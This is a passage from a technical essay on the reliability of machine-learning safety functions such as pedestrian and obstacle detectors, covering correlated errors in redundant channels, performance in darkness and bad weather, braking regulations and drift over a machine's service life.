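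Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that come from two different processes, each with its own difficulties. The covariance between the two difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Suppose a camera has trouble with people whose clothes match the floor, and a radar has trouble with people who stand still. Each group makes up 1% of people, nobody belongs to both, and the miss rates are those of the previous example. About two people in 100,000 are then missed by both sensors, a fifth of what independence predicts. Different sensors can therefore do better than independent ones, provided that what is hard for one is easy for the other. A person behind a pillar that blocks both sensors is hard for the camera and the radar alike.

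### Measured correlations between neural networks

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) measured how strongly the errors of different classifiers correlate. They work for the insurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, and were interested in losses that strike many customers at once. They trained several kinds of image model on the same 2,000 small photographs and tested them on 500 more. Two convolutional networks (the usual type for images) of different depth had strongly correlated errors, as did two methods based on decision trees. The correlation between the convolutional networks and the other kinds of model was weak. Errors were more widely correlated among language models trained to classify financial news, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models' shared transformer architecture. They deliberately did not optimise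 the image models, and the test set was small, so the pattern is more informative than the exact values.

Gottschalk and colleagues report correlations for pairs of small convolutional networks. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65, respectively. Adding a layer to one network or using different starting weights made almost no difference. This agrees with Li and colleagues, since a convolutional network with one more layer is still the same kind of model.

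Gottschalk and colleagues trained five networks that each recognised 91% of the letters. All five were wrong together on about 4% of the letters, compared with about six in a million if their errors had been independent.

They also tried to train networks to make different errors, by penalising a network for repeating the other's mistakes. A mild penalty raised the accuracy of a pair from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but mainly by making the single networks worse, as their average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

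Giving each of five networks a different view of the same three-dimensional digit worked better, with a mean correlation of about 0.25. All five still failed together on about 3% of the digits, roughly thirty times the rate expected from their individual error rates if their failures were independent. These are toy problems, and a camera paired with a radar may do better than five views of one digit. Gottschalk and colleagues make the same reservation and conclude only that nobody can take independence for granted.

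For the eighth of the images on which the two networks were most certain, the correlation between their errors was 0.99 or higher, so when one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. A rule that flags only uncertain outputs would miss these shared errors.

Developers can check whether their own channels fail independently by running them on the same test cases and comparing the number of joint failures with the number expected if failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) does this for programs written by AI agents, using a million test cases and Knight and Leveson's statistical test. If two sensors each miss 1% of people and fail independently, 10,000 encounters should contain about one joint miss, compared with 81 in the example with 1% hard cases.

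*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes redundancy effectiveness, the fraction of the improvement expected from independent channels that voting achieves. For two equal channels, either of which can stop the machine, it equals 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A high value can be misleading at low error rates. With a miss rate of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.01, redundancy effectiveness is 99%, yet joint misses are eleven times as frequent as independence predicts.

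Proving that a correlation is low enough takes a lot of data. Two channels that each miss one person in a thousand can reach a joint miss rate of 10⁻⁶ only if the correlation between their misses is not much above 0.001. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that confirming this takes roughly three million observations of both channels, even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the combined system directly would take about as many. Redundancy therefore reduces the testing needed only if there are other grounds for believing the channels are independent. Bayesian methods can account for the strength of those grounds.

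### Six cameras on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, give such grounds for a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h on ordinary open lines. The hazard is that the detector reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the tolerable rate of this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

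They assume two demands a day, or 2/24 per hour, counting both obstacles and degraded images. From published results they conclude that conventional image processing and neural networks both currently miss at least 2% of obstacles, and they use 4% in their example. A single channel with that 4% miss rate would fail dangerously 3.3 × 10⁻³ times an hour, 33,000 times the limit.

They therefore combine two channels in a module. One uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network, and each has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. A voter, the component that compares the results, reports an obstacle if either channel does. If the channels miss obstacles independently, the module misses 0.04², or 0.16%, of them. Gleirscher and colleagues also modelled faults in the sensors, the communication links and the voter, and found them insignificant compared with the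 classification errors.

The paper gives a hazard rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, but its own inputs give (2/24) × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, about twice as much. The printed value is close to the result for one demand a day instead of two. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a later report from the same group, gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error does not affect the final result.

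A single module is still 1,300 times above the limit, so the design uses three, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. All three must then miss the same obstacle for the function to fail dangerously:

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This rate is about 1/290 of the limit, so in theory six channels that each miss one obstacle in 25 together meet SIL 3. With two modules, the rate would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, about twice the limit.

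### The coupon-collector test for unseen obstacles

Each channel also has to be tested for kinds of obstacle it never recognises, the equivalent of the blind spot above. Gleirscher and colleagues base their test on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of picture cards if each packet contains one random card. For ten equally common cards, the average is 29 packets.

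A mathematical analysis of the trained network identifies classes of obstacle images, each containing images that the network processes in the same way. The tester draws random images from a large obstacle database until every known class has appeared at least once, and repeats this run many times. The tester then assumes that there is one more class, which the network mistakes for a clear track, and calculates how many further runs would almost certainly include an image from it. If no such image appears in those runs, the tester concludes with the chosen confidence that the list of classes is complete.

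This conclusion applies only to classes above a certain size. A class that makes up 1% of obstacles has a 95% chance of appearing in 299 random images, but a class that makes up one in a million needs three million images. If all six channels of the three-module detector are blind to a class that makes up more than 1.2 in a million obstacles, misses of that class alone exceed the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Finding a class of that size with 95% confidence takes about 2.5 million random images.

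Peleska and colleagues note that no public image database of railway obstacles exists, and they tried out their analysis of the network on handwritten digits. They planned the test for trains with invented inputs: ten types of obstacle, at most two of them on the track at once, and 330 classes of misclassified images with a total share of 4%. The coupon-collector formula then gives an average of about 53,000 images for a single run to cover every class.

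### Is the independence credible?

Gleirscher and colleagues first argue for independence on the basis of hardware, since separate cameras, boards and power supplies are unlikely to break down at the same time. They accept that fog, snow or a sandstorm affects both cameras in a module, but expect at least one channel to detect this because its images turn into white noise or stop changing and show no recognisable shapes. The train then makes an emergency stop. This is plausible for dense fog. In light fog or at dusk, however, the images still contain shapes but with less contrast, and both channels may miss more obstacles without either reporting a fault.

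Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for the remaining possibility, that the two channels evaluate images in a similar way. An algorithm marks the pixels that were essential for each channel's result, and a chi-square test, a standard check for dependence, compares the two sets of marked pixels over many images. If the test finds a dependence, the developer retrains the network or changes its structure. If it finds none, Gleirscher and colleagues infer that the two channels also miss obstacles independently.

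The inference does not hold, because channels that rely on different pixels can still miss the same obstacle. One channel may rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its surface, yet both may overlook a grey boulder on grey ballast. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the boulder is a hard input for both. The test can also fail in the opposite direction. When two channels both recognise an obstacle correctly, both should rely on the pixels where it is, so their marked pixels will coincide even if nothing is wrong.

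Testing the misses themselves would be more direct, as Gottschalk and colleagues did. Their chi-square tests rejected independence for every pair of networks, including those trained on separate images. This test is practical for one module, because 10,000 images of obstacles should contain about 16 joint misses if the channels are independent. Testing three modules would take far too many images, since independent channels would all miss the same obstacle only about once in 240 million obstacles.

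The independence claim matters most for the three modules, since the result depends on the cube of 0.0016. The pixel test compares the two channels inside a module. Gleirscher and colleagues assume the modules are independent of each other because their training and image recognition software differ. But all six cameras film the same track in the same light.

A small shared portion is enough to undo the result. The table shows the hazard rate if all three modules have a given share of their misses in common:

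| Share of a module's misses common to all three | Dangerous failures per hour | Compared with the limit of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| none (independent) | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | equal |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times higher |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times higher |
| all | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times higher |

To meet the limit, no more than about one in 1,300 of a module's misses may be common to all three modules. Hardware engineers call this fraction the beta factor and usually assume it is a few per cent even for well-separated channels. For networks that process the same scene, the measured correlations suggest a much larger fraction.

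The case is strongest for pairing a neural network with conventional image processing, because Li and colleagues found only weak correlations between very different kinds of model. Gleirscher and colleagues also suggest adding radar or laser sensors, so that the sensors would not all depend on visible light. They acknowledge that EN 50129, the railway standard for safety-related electronics, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults and does not cover the remaining errors of a trained network.

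The same arithmetic sets a target for the robot arm. At ten encounters an hour, PL d permits one missed encounter in ten million. If two channels share 1% of their misses, the second channel reduces the miss rate by a factor of 100 at most, so each channel may miss no more than one person in 100,000, which is demanding for a single classifier. With a correlation of 0.25, the lowest that Gottschalk and colleagues measured without sacrificing accuracy, the second channel reduces the miss rate by only a factor of four.

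### False alarms and shared components

Each added channel also adds false alarms, because any of the six can stop the train. Peleska and colleagues therefore consider a voter that brakes only if at least two of three modules report an obstacle. A dangerous failure then occurs if two modules miss the obstacle. Even if the modules fail fully independently, the rate of dangerous failures rises to 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the miss rate of each channel would have to fall from 4% to about 2.5% to meet the limit again.

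Measures to avoid false alarms can also make one sensor depend on another. Suppose the designer of the robot cell adds a laser scanner, which detects any object within range regardless of its appearance. Transport vehicles would then stop the arm too, so the designer lets the camera's classifier mute the scanner whenever it classifies an object as a vehicle. If the classifier mistakes a crouching person for a vehicle, that single error keeps both sensors from stopping the arm.

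*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes a similar fault in software that processes a satellite catalogue. Two verification paths imported the same table of status codes, so they always interpreted a code the same way, and the errors were found only when someone compared the results with the catalogue's own definitions. Training labels can have the same effect. If annotators leave people unmarked when more than half of the body is hidden, every network trained on those labels learns to ignore such people, whatever its architecture. Li and colleagues expect a similar problem when different suppliers adapt models from one foundation model, a large general-purpose network, because all the adapted models are likely to inherit its defects. Two suppliers' detectors can therefore miss the same objects even if the companies have never exchanged code or images.

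## How is reliability required and checked by day, by night and in bad weather?

A classifier that recognises nearly everyone at noon may overlook many more people at midnight. A requirement can limit the classifier's average failure rate over all operating hours, or set a separate limit for each condition, such as daylight, darkness and rain. A classifier can meet the average limit and still exceed the limit for darkness.

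### One average or a limit for each condition

Suppose the robot arm works by day for 80% of its hours, with 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and by night for the other 20%, with 2 × 10⁻⁵. The average is

0.8 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.2 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is less than half the PL b limit of 10⁻⁵. But the night rate is twice the limit, and 83% of dangerous failures happen at night.

A limit L on the average failure rate over all operating hours permits a higher failure rate in a condition the rarer that condition is. If a condition makes up a share s of the hours and the function never fails at other times, its failure rate in that condition can be as high as L/s without exceeding the limit.

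| Share of operating hours | Highest rate in that condition if the average is to stay within 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 10⁻³ |

Heavy snow might make up 1% of an outdoor machine's operating hours, and the function could then fail once in a thousand hours of snow and still pass.

The average also depends on the shift plan. If the plant adds night shifts until more than 47% of the hours are dark, the average exceeds the PL b limit too, even though neither failure rate has changed.

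The people who work in the dark bear the extra risk. If twenty people share ten encounters an hour with the arm by day, and one cleaner passes it once an hour at night, each day worker faces an average of 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The cleaner faces the full night rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 400 times as high. On the road, pedestrians who walk after dark bear the extra risk in the same way.

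A weak classifier can meet even a separate hourly limit for the night, because fewer encounters mean fewer failures. In this example, the classifier misses one encounter in ten million by day and one in 50,000 by night. If the cleaner passed only once in ten hours, the night rate would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and meet PL b, but each pass would be as dangerous as before. The night requirement therefore also needs a limit on the probability of missing an encounter, or at least a stated demand rate.

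The argument for averaging the failure rate over all conditions is that an injury is equally bad at any hour, so the total number is what matters. Suppose it snows during 0.5% of operating hours, and the failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour in snow and 10⁻⁶ per hour the rest of the time. Eliminating every failure in snow would lower the average by 10⁻⁷ per hour, while halving the failures in the other hours would lower it by about five times as much. A developer who can make only one of these improvements would prevent more injuries by halving the failures outside snow, but a separate limit for each condition would force the developer to improve performance in snow instead.

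Whether this argument applies depends on what happens without the safety function. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when the driver fails to react, adds to the protection the driver already gives. A system that works well by day and poorly by night still prevents injuries, so withholding it because of its night performance would help nobody. The robot arm, by contrast, is allowed to run without a fence only because it has the safety function. Darkness does not make any answer in the ISO 13849-1 decision tree more favourable for the cleaner. A limit for each condition is therefore the better choice for the arm, even though PFH is defined as an average and a manufacturer could defend averaging over day and night.

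Failure limits for separate operating conditions become impossible to meet if the conditions are defined too narrowly. Every classifier has some scene that it never recognises, such as a person in grey overalls kneeling in front of a grey conveyor. If that scene were a condition of its own, the classifier could not meet any failure limit for it. A usable condition, such as light level or rainfall, lasts for some time, affects everyone near the machine and can be measured by an instrument without the classifier's help. Each extra condition also needs its own test hours.

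### What darkness, glare and rain do to sensors

Less light reaches the camera in the dark. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 1.6 millimetres during an exposure of 1/1000 of a second and 64 millimetres during one of 1/25 of a second. Amplifying the signal avoids the longer exposure but also amplifies the noise. On an unlit road, the light comes from the car's headlamps and weakens with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian 80 metres away receives about a quarter of the light that reaches one at 40 metres.

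Glare causes a different problem, because a camera can record only a limited range of brightness in one image. When it adjusts to a low sun or oncoming headlamps, a person in the shade beside them may appear uniformly black. During a night drive, FHWA, the US highway authority, measured 0.1 to 1.3 lux on a dark stretch and 3.5 to 5.7 lux when headlamps came the other way. (Lux is the unit for light falling on a surface, and an overcast day gives several thousand.) Detecting people may therefore be hardest at the brightest moments of a night drive.

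In the 2021 conference paper *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues add that cameras are briefly blinded when a car enters or leaves a tunnel, and that sunlight at certain angles can blind a particular camera. They recommend a lidar, which scans the surroundings with laser light, for tunnels and a redundant sensor for sunlight. Tracking software can also predict where a pedestrian is while the camera is blinded, if the camera saw the pedestrian beforehand.

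Raindrops on the lens distort the image, and dirt blocks the same part of every image until somebody cleans the lens. The misses they cause persist from one image to the next, so combining nine or eleven consecutive images gives little protection against them.

Light also affects false alarms. Truck drivers told US regulators that shadows from an overpass had set off their automatic brakes, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Because such shadows form in sunshine, a system can miss the most people at night but raise the most false alarms on bright days. The limit on false alarms should therefore also apply to each condition separately.

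Other sensors remove some of these weaknesses and bring their own:

| Sensor | What it improves | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Camera with infrared lamp | Lights the scene without dazzling anyone | Range of the lamp, fog, dirt on the lens |
| Thermal camera | Detects body heat in complete darkness | Surroundings near body temperature, thick clothing, glass |
| Radar | Works in darkness, glare and most fog | Coarse outlines, weak echoes from people, people who stand still beside metal |
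| Lidar | Brings its own light and measures distance | Fog, heavy rain and spray, which scatter the laser light |

A second sensor helps little in a condition that impairs both. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 0.1% of people in clear air and 20% in fog, that 2% of encounters happen in fog, and that the two sensors' misses are independent within each condition. Each sensor then misses 0.5% of people overall, and both miss the same person in about 800 of every million encounters, nearly all of them in fog. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives only 25 in a million, which is too low by a factor of 32. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for programs; here the weather is the source of difficulty. Calculating the joint miss rate separately for each condition avoids the error.

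### Writing the conditions down

"Suitable for day and night" is too vague to test. A specification needs a measurable quantity for each condition, a range for it and a place to measure it. For an outdoor machine, that could be the light level in lux, the visibility in metres, the rainfall in millimetres per hour and the share of the lens that dirt may cover. For the robot arm at PL d, part of the specification might look like this:

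| Condition | Range, measured at floor level | Share of hours | Encounters per hour | Permitted probability of missing an encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight and lamps | 300 to 2,000 lux | 70% | 10 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Lamps only | 150 to 300 lux | 25% | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Low sun through the windows | above 2,000 lux in patches | 5% | 10 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Lamps failed | below 150 lux | faults only | not applicable | excluded, the arm stops |

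*Invented specification with a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour in each condition.*

Low sun needs its own row because light level alone doesn't describe contrast. Two halls can both average 1,000 lux even if one is evenly lit and the other has a bright strip across a dark floor.

Si and colleagues propose stating the reliability of pedestrian detection separately for people 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres away, because a car needs about 10 metres to brake from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h. Their measure has no separate values for different light conditions, but distance and light should be considered together. For example, a detector that works at 50 metres by day and at 25 metres by night is adequate for 30 km/h at any hour, but for 50 km/h only by day.

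The developer then has to report test results by condition. If nine in ten test images show daylight and the detector misses 2% of people overall, it may miss 1% by day and 11% by night. Readers can't work out the size of this gap from a published overall score unless the test set records the light level of each image.

A specification that divides light levels into ranges can easily miss transitions such as dusk. If "day" means more than 1,000 lux and "night" less than 10, the specification leaves out the levels in between, which occur when people go home from work. Dusk is also technically awkward because automatic headlamps come on at different light levels and after different delays depending on the car model, so at the same moment one car lights the pedestrian ahead and another does not. Adjacent ranges should therefore meet without a gap, and testers should include the boundary as well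 as the middle of each range.

IEC TS 62998-1 treats the environment as a distinct cause of failure and sets separate limits on the loss of detection it causes. These limits have to be strict. For example, suppose that fog or a dirty lens hides everyone from the robot's camera for a share q of the time, and that the system does not detect this. With ten encounters an hour, the arm then has 10 × q dangerous failures per hour, so PL d requires q to be below 10⁻⁷, or about three seconds in a year of continuous operation. No outdoor camera can be guaranteed a clear view for all but three seconds a year, so the system has to detect when the camera cannot see people and stop the machine.

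### Excluding a condition

A manufacturer may also exclude a condition, for instance by specifying that the arm works only above 150 lux. Light will still drop below that level when lamps fail, so the safety function has to detect this and bring the machine to a safe state. An instruction in the manual not to run the arm in the dark is not enough.

Suppose the hall lighting fails twice a year for an hour each time, ten people an hour come near the arm, and the classifier misses half of them in the dark. Without further measures, the classifier misses ten encounters a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻³ per hour, more than a thousand times the PL d limit. If a light sensor stops the arm in the dark, the system stays within the limit as long as the sensor misses no more than about one outage in 1,100. A simple light sensor with a self-test can plausibly achieve that, and it is far easier to verify than a classifier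 for dark halls. However, the sensor becomes part of the safety function, so its failures count toward the same limit.

Excluding a rare condition causes little downtime. If the manufacturer excluded the whole night, the arm would stand still for a fifth of its planned hours, and people at the plant would have a motive to bypass the light sensor. The failure-rate calculation must also leave out the standstill hours, because counting them would lower the rate without making anybody safer.

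Vehicles have no equally simple safe state. A driverless train in fog can slow down enough to stop within the visible distance, and halving its speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. An AEB system can only warn the driver that it is unavailable. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the proposed US requirements would make the system tell the driver about malfunctions and about adjustments that keep it from meeting the performance requirements. The warning lets the driver compensate, but the pedestrian loses the extra protection when the driver also sees poorly. Some conditions, such as the glare at the end of a tunnel, arrive faster than anyone can react to a warning.

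### Emergency braking after dark

AEB for pedestrians is the most widely used function of this kind, and several sources indicate that it works less well in the dark. When David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, welcomed a new US rule on AEB in 2024, he said the institute's research had shown that existing pedestrian systems "weren't performing well in the dark" (Automotive World, *IIHS welcomes new AEB rule, laments delayed timeline*). The institute had therefore asked for a darkness requirement.

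Newer track tests show that the problem persists in recent cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, tested model year 2025 cars for its consumer rating programme. *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) reports the preliminary result that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. This result does not include a failure rate or separate the effect of darkness from that of speed.

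The Tesla Model Y did better. In May 2026 NHTSA confirmed that the version built since 12 November 2025 was the first model to pass the programme's new tests, including the one for pedestrian braking. Auto123's *Tesla Model Y first model to pass new NHTSA safety tests* reports that Tesla ran the tests itself and sent the data to NHTSA for review. NHTSA plans to run the new tests independently from model year 2027. The agency is also investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system, copes with fog, dust and sun glare. The inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Full Self-Driving and emergency braking are separate functions, so the inquiry doesn't contradict the pass. But passing the tests doesn't show how a camera performs in conditions they don't cover.

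### The US rule and the UN regulation

FMVSS No. 127, the US safety standard for automatic emergency braking in light vehicles, issued by NHTSA in May 2024, sets separate requirements for day and night. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid any collision with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), and must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. It must brake automatically for a vehicle at speeds up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (about 73 km/h). The standard also includes tests for braking without cause. A car that hits a pedestrian in the dark fails even if it stops for every pedestrian by day. The standard therefore sets a limit for each condition, but each limit is a test the car must pass instead of a failure rate.

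Car makers do not yet have to meet the standard. An amendment in November 2024 corrected the test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, but left most of the rule unchanged (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large manufacturers, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

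On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. Administrator Jonathan Morrison explained that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA completes the rulemaking, as Jacob notes, although some trade publications, including Land Line, reported the extension as already decided. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the manufacturers argue in their lawsuit that the rule is practically impossible to meet with available technology. They object above all to the 62 mph requirement for vehicles ahead, so the dispute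 is only partly about darkness.

UN Regulation No. 152 covers the same function in countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules. Stricter requirements for the pedestrian test have been phasing in since May 2024. The regulation's introduction is reproduced in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft that would apply the regulation to new models in Australia from November 2027. The introduction acknowledges that the required performance "cannot be achieved in all conditions" and lists weather and road grip among the reasons. It also states that false braking should not be so common that drivers switch the system off.

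Night performance appears to be a gap in the regulation, so UN approval does not necessarily show that a car brakes for pedestrians in the dark. In September 2025 Germany, drawing on research by its federal highway institute, proposed that the responsible UN working party take up emergency braking for pedestrians at night. Several delegations reacted positively, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). The January 2026 agenda, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2026), included an exchange of views on making the systems more reliable.

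Rain lengthens a car's stopping distance and makes pedestrians harder to detect. The regulation defines a dry road with good grip as one on which a car can decelerate at 9 m/s², or at its design maximum if that is lower. At 9 m/s², a car travelling at 45 mph, the highest speed in the US requirement for pedestrians, stops in 22.5 metres. If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres. The detector then has to recognise the pedestrian from about 18 metres farther away, through rain, so a result from a dry track in clear air is weak evidence of performance on a wet night.

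### What a few passed runs show

A test on a track consists of a few runs with a dummy. If a car passes all of them, the confidence bound, which is the highest failure probability still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, remains high:

| Runs, all passed | Failure probability per run could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |

A car that hits the dummy in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row. Five passes by day don't strengthen the evidence from five passes by night, so the bound for the night remains 45%. For comparison, the specification for the robot arm permitted one missed encounter in two million under lamps alone.

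Even these bounds hold only if the runs are a random sample of real encounters. On the track, the same dummy crosses in the same clothes at a known place, and developers can tune the system to these conditions. Passing is therefore weak evidence of how the system will respond to a person in a dark coat pushing a bicycle.

A failed test run is much more informative than a passed one. If a car hits the dummy once in five runs, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability in that scenario is at least 1%. A few runs in the dark can therefore show that a system is far too unreliable at night, which is how NHTSA found the shortcomings of the 2025 models. A manufacturer needs a different kind of evidence to support a claim of one miss in a million.

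## What must hold for performance to last over months and years?

Track tests measure a car's performance on the day of the test, but cars and robot arms stay in service for years. At a constant rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, one robot arm has a 16% chance of a failure in twenty years, and a thousand arms would have about 175 failures. Keeping the chance for a single arm below 1% over the same period would require a rate under 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the PL e range.

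These figures are valid only if the failure rate stays constant. If it starts at 10⁻⁶ per hour and doubles after every five years, the expected number of failures per arm over the twenty years rises from 0.18 to 0.66, and the chance of at least one rises to 48%. The average rate is then 3.75 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which meets only PL b, and data from the first five years would not show the increase.

### What can change in twenty years

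A classifier's parameters stay fixed unless somebody updates them, but whether it recognises a person also depends on the camera, the scene and what people wear. Engineers call changes in these conditions drift, whether they are gradual or sudden.

| Change | Course | Encounters affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens, ageing sensor or lamps | Gradual | At first those in one part of the image, later all |
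| Camera knocked aside or remounted | Sudden, lasts until repair | Everyone in the area the camera no longer covers |
| New work clothes, vehicles or shelving | Sudden, lasts | Only people in those clothes or places |
| Seasons | Returns every year | Depends on light, temperature and clothing |
| Software or model update | Sudden, often in every machine at once | Unknown until tested |

A change that affects few people can dominate the failure rate, even when the camera and software stay the same. Suppose contractors in white coveralls start work in the hall and account for 5% of the ten encounters an hour. If the classifier misses one in a thousand of these encounters, that adds 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, 500 times the PL d limit.

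### Drift in recorded images

A fixed thermal camera filmed the same place over eight months, and ChaLearn's *2022 Seasons in Drift Challenge at ECCV* (2022) used the footage to compare detectors trained on images from a single day. It scored them by mean average precision (mAP), a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there.

| Detector | January | April | July | September |
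|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.305 | 0.307 | 0.231 | 0.296 |
| Second entry | 0.306 | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.142 |
| Baseline | 0.155 | 0.115 | 0.064 | 0.044 |

In January the two leading entries were nearly equal, but in September one scored twice as high as the other. A buyer could not have known from a January test which one would last. The best entry recovered after July, so its decline was seasonal.

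Newer detectors score higher but still vary with the season. *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection* (Zaben and Islam, 2026) used an extended version of the same data and adapted the training to thermal images, for instance by leaving out artificial colour changes. Its detector reached an mAP of 0.610 in February, 0.438 in April and 0.505 overall. The *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (2026) used the same extended data and scored entries by month as well as overall, because an overall score hides such differences. A fall in mAP cannot be converted into missed encounters per hour, because mAP covers several kinds of object and counts errors image by image.

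Drift can also be slow. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) tested image classifiers on satellite photographs from later years than their training data. One model, retrained on data up to each of ten cut-off years, kept acceptable accuracy for four to six years after each cut-off, about five on average. Another method was more accurate at first but lost its advantage sooner. The five-year average cannot be used to predict how long a classifier will stay accurate in a factory hall, where workers' appearance can change overnight if management issues new overalls.

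The pace of change also differs between sites with the same equipment. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) used an index to measure how much the mix of animals in front of wildlife cameras changes from one period to the next. One camera scored 0.77 and another 0.12. The study also found that recognition stayed difficult even when training and test images came from similar periods, so a month of poor results does not by itself prove drift.

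Developers usually test on images held back at random from the same months as the training images. *Drift Happens* (2026) points out that a model can do well on such a test and still fail on later data, and proposes a drift matrix instead. The developer trains one model on the first month, one on the first two months and so on, and tests each on every month separately. For the robot arm, a year of recordings would show how much accuracy a model trained on data up to March loses by June or November. The recordings can't show the effect of a change that did not occur that year.

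### Brief errors and lasting losses

Most missed detections affect only one encounter, and the next person is as likely to be recognised as before. But if a forklift knocks the camera aside, the function misses everyone in the area the camera no longer covers until somebody notices. If a designer counts this as one dangerous failure, like a broken component, it has the same weight as one overlooked person, although it may lead to hundreds of missed encounters. The designer can avoid this by counting missed encounters instead.

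How many there are depends on how soon a test finds the loss. Suppose such losses occur at a rate of λ per hour and a test every T hours reveals them. A loss begins at a random moment between two tests, so it lasts T/2 on average before the next test finds it. The function is therefore in a failed state for a share of the time equal to

λ × T / 2

Engineers use this formula to calculate the PFD of a single channel with a periodic test, called a proof test. It holds if λT is well below one, the test reveals every loss, and the machine stays stopped until repair. The table uses an assumed rate of one undetected loss in ten years of continuous operation, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

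| Test interval | Share of time failed | Missed encounters a year at one demand a year | Missed encounters a year at ten an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 0.05 | 4,380 |
| One month | 0.42% | 0.0042 | 365 |
| One week | 0.096% | 0.00096 | 84 |
| One day | 0.014% | 0.00014 | 12 |
| One minute | 0.00001% | 10⁻⁷ | 0.008 |

A monthly test is enough for SIL 2 if the function is rarely demanded. At ten encounters an hour, PL d permits only about 0.009 missed encounters a year, so the test has to run about once a minute and must therefore be automatic. People around a busy robot arm would probably notice within hours that it no longer stops for them, but perhaps only because it hits somebody. On a quiet railway line, months may pass before an obstacle shows that the detector no longer works.

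A test that misses some losses is much weaker than its interval suggests. If the daily test reveals 90% of losses and the other 10% go undetected for twenty years, the share of time failed is roughly 10%, about 700 times the value in the table. The undetected losses account for nearly all of that time, so testing hourly instead of daily would barely change the result.

### Checks during operation

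The simplest automatic check uses a pattern painted at the edges of the monitored floor. Software can look for the pattern in every image and stop the arm if the pattern moves, blurs or disappears. This reveals a displaced camera, a failed lamp or dirt in front of the pattern, but not whether the classifier still recognises people. A person-shaped dummy that swings into view at the start of each shift tests the whole chain from camera to contactor, but only with one figure in one set of clothes, so it would not have revealed the problem with the white coveralls.

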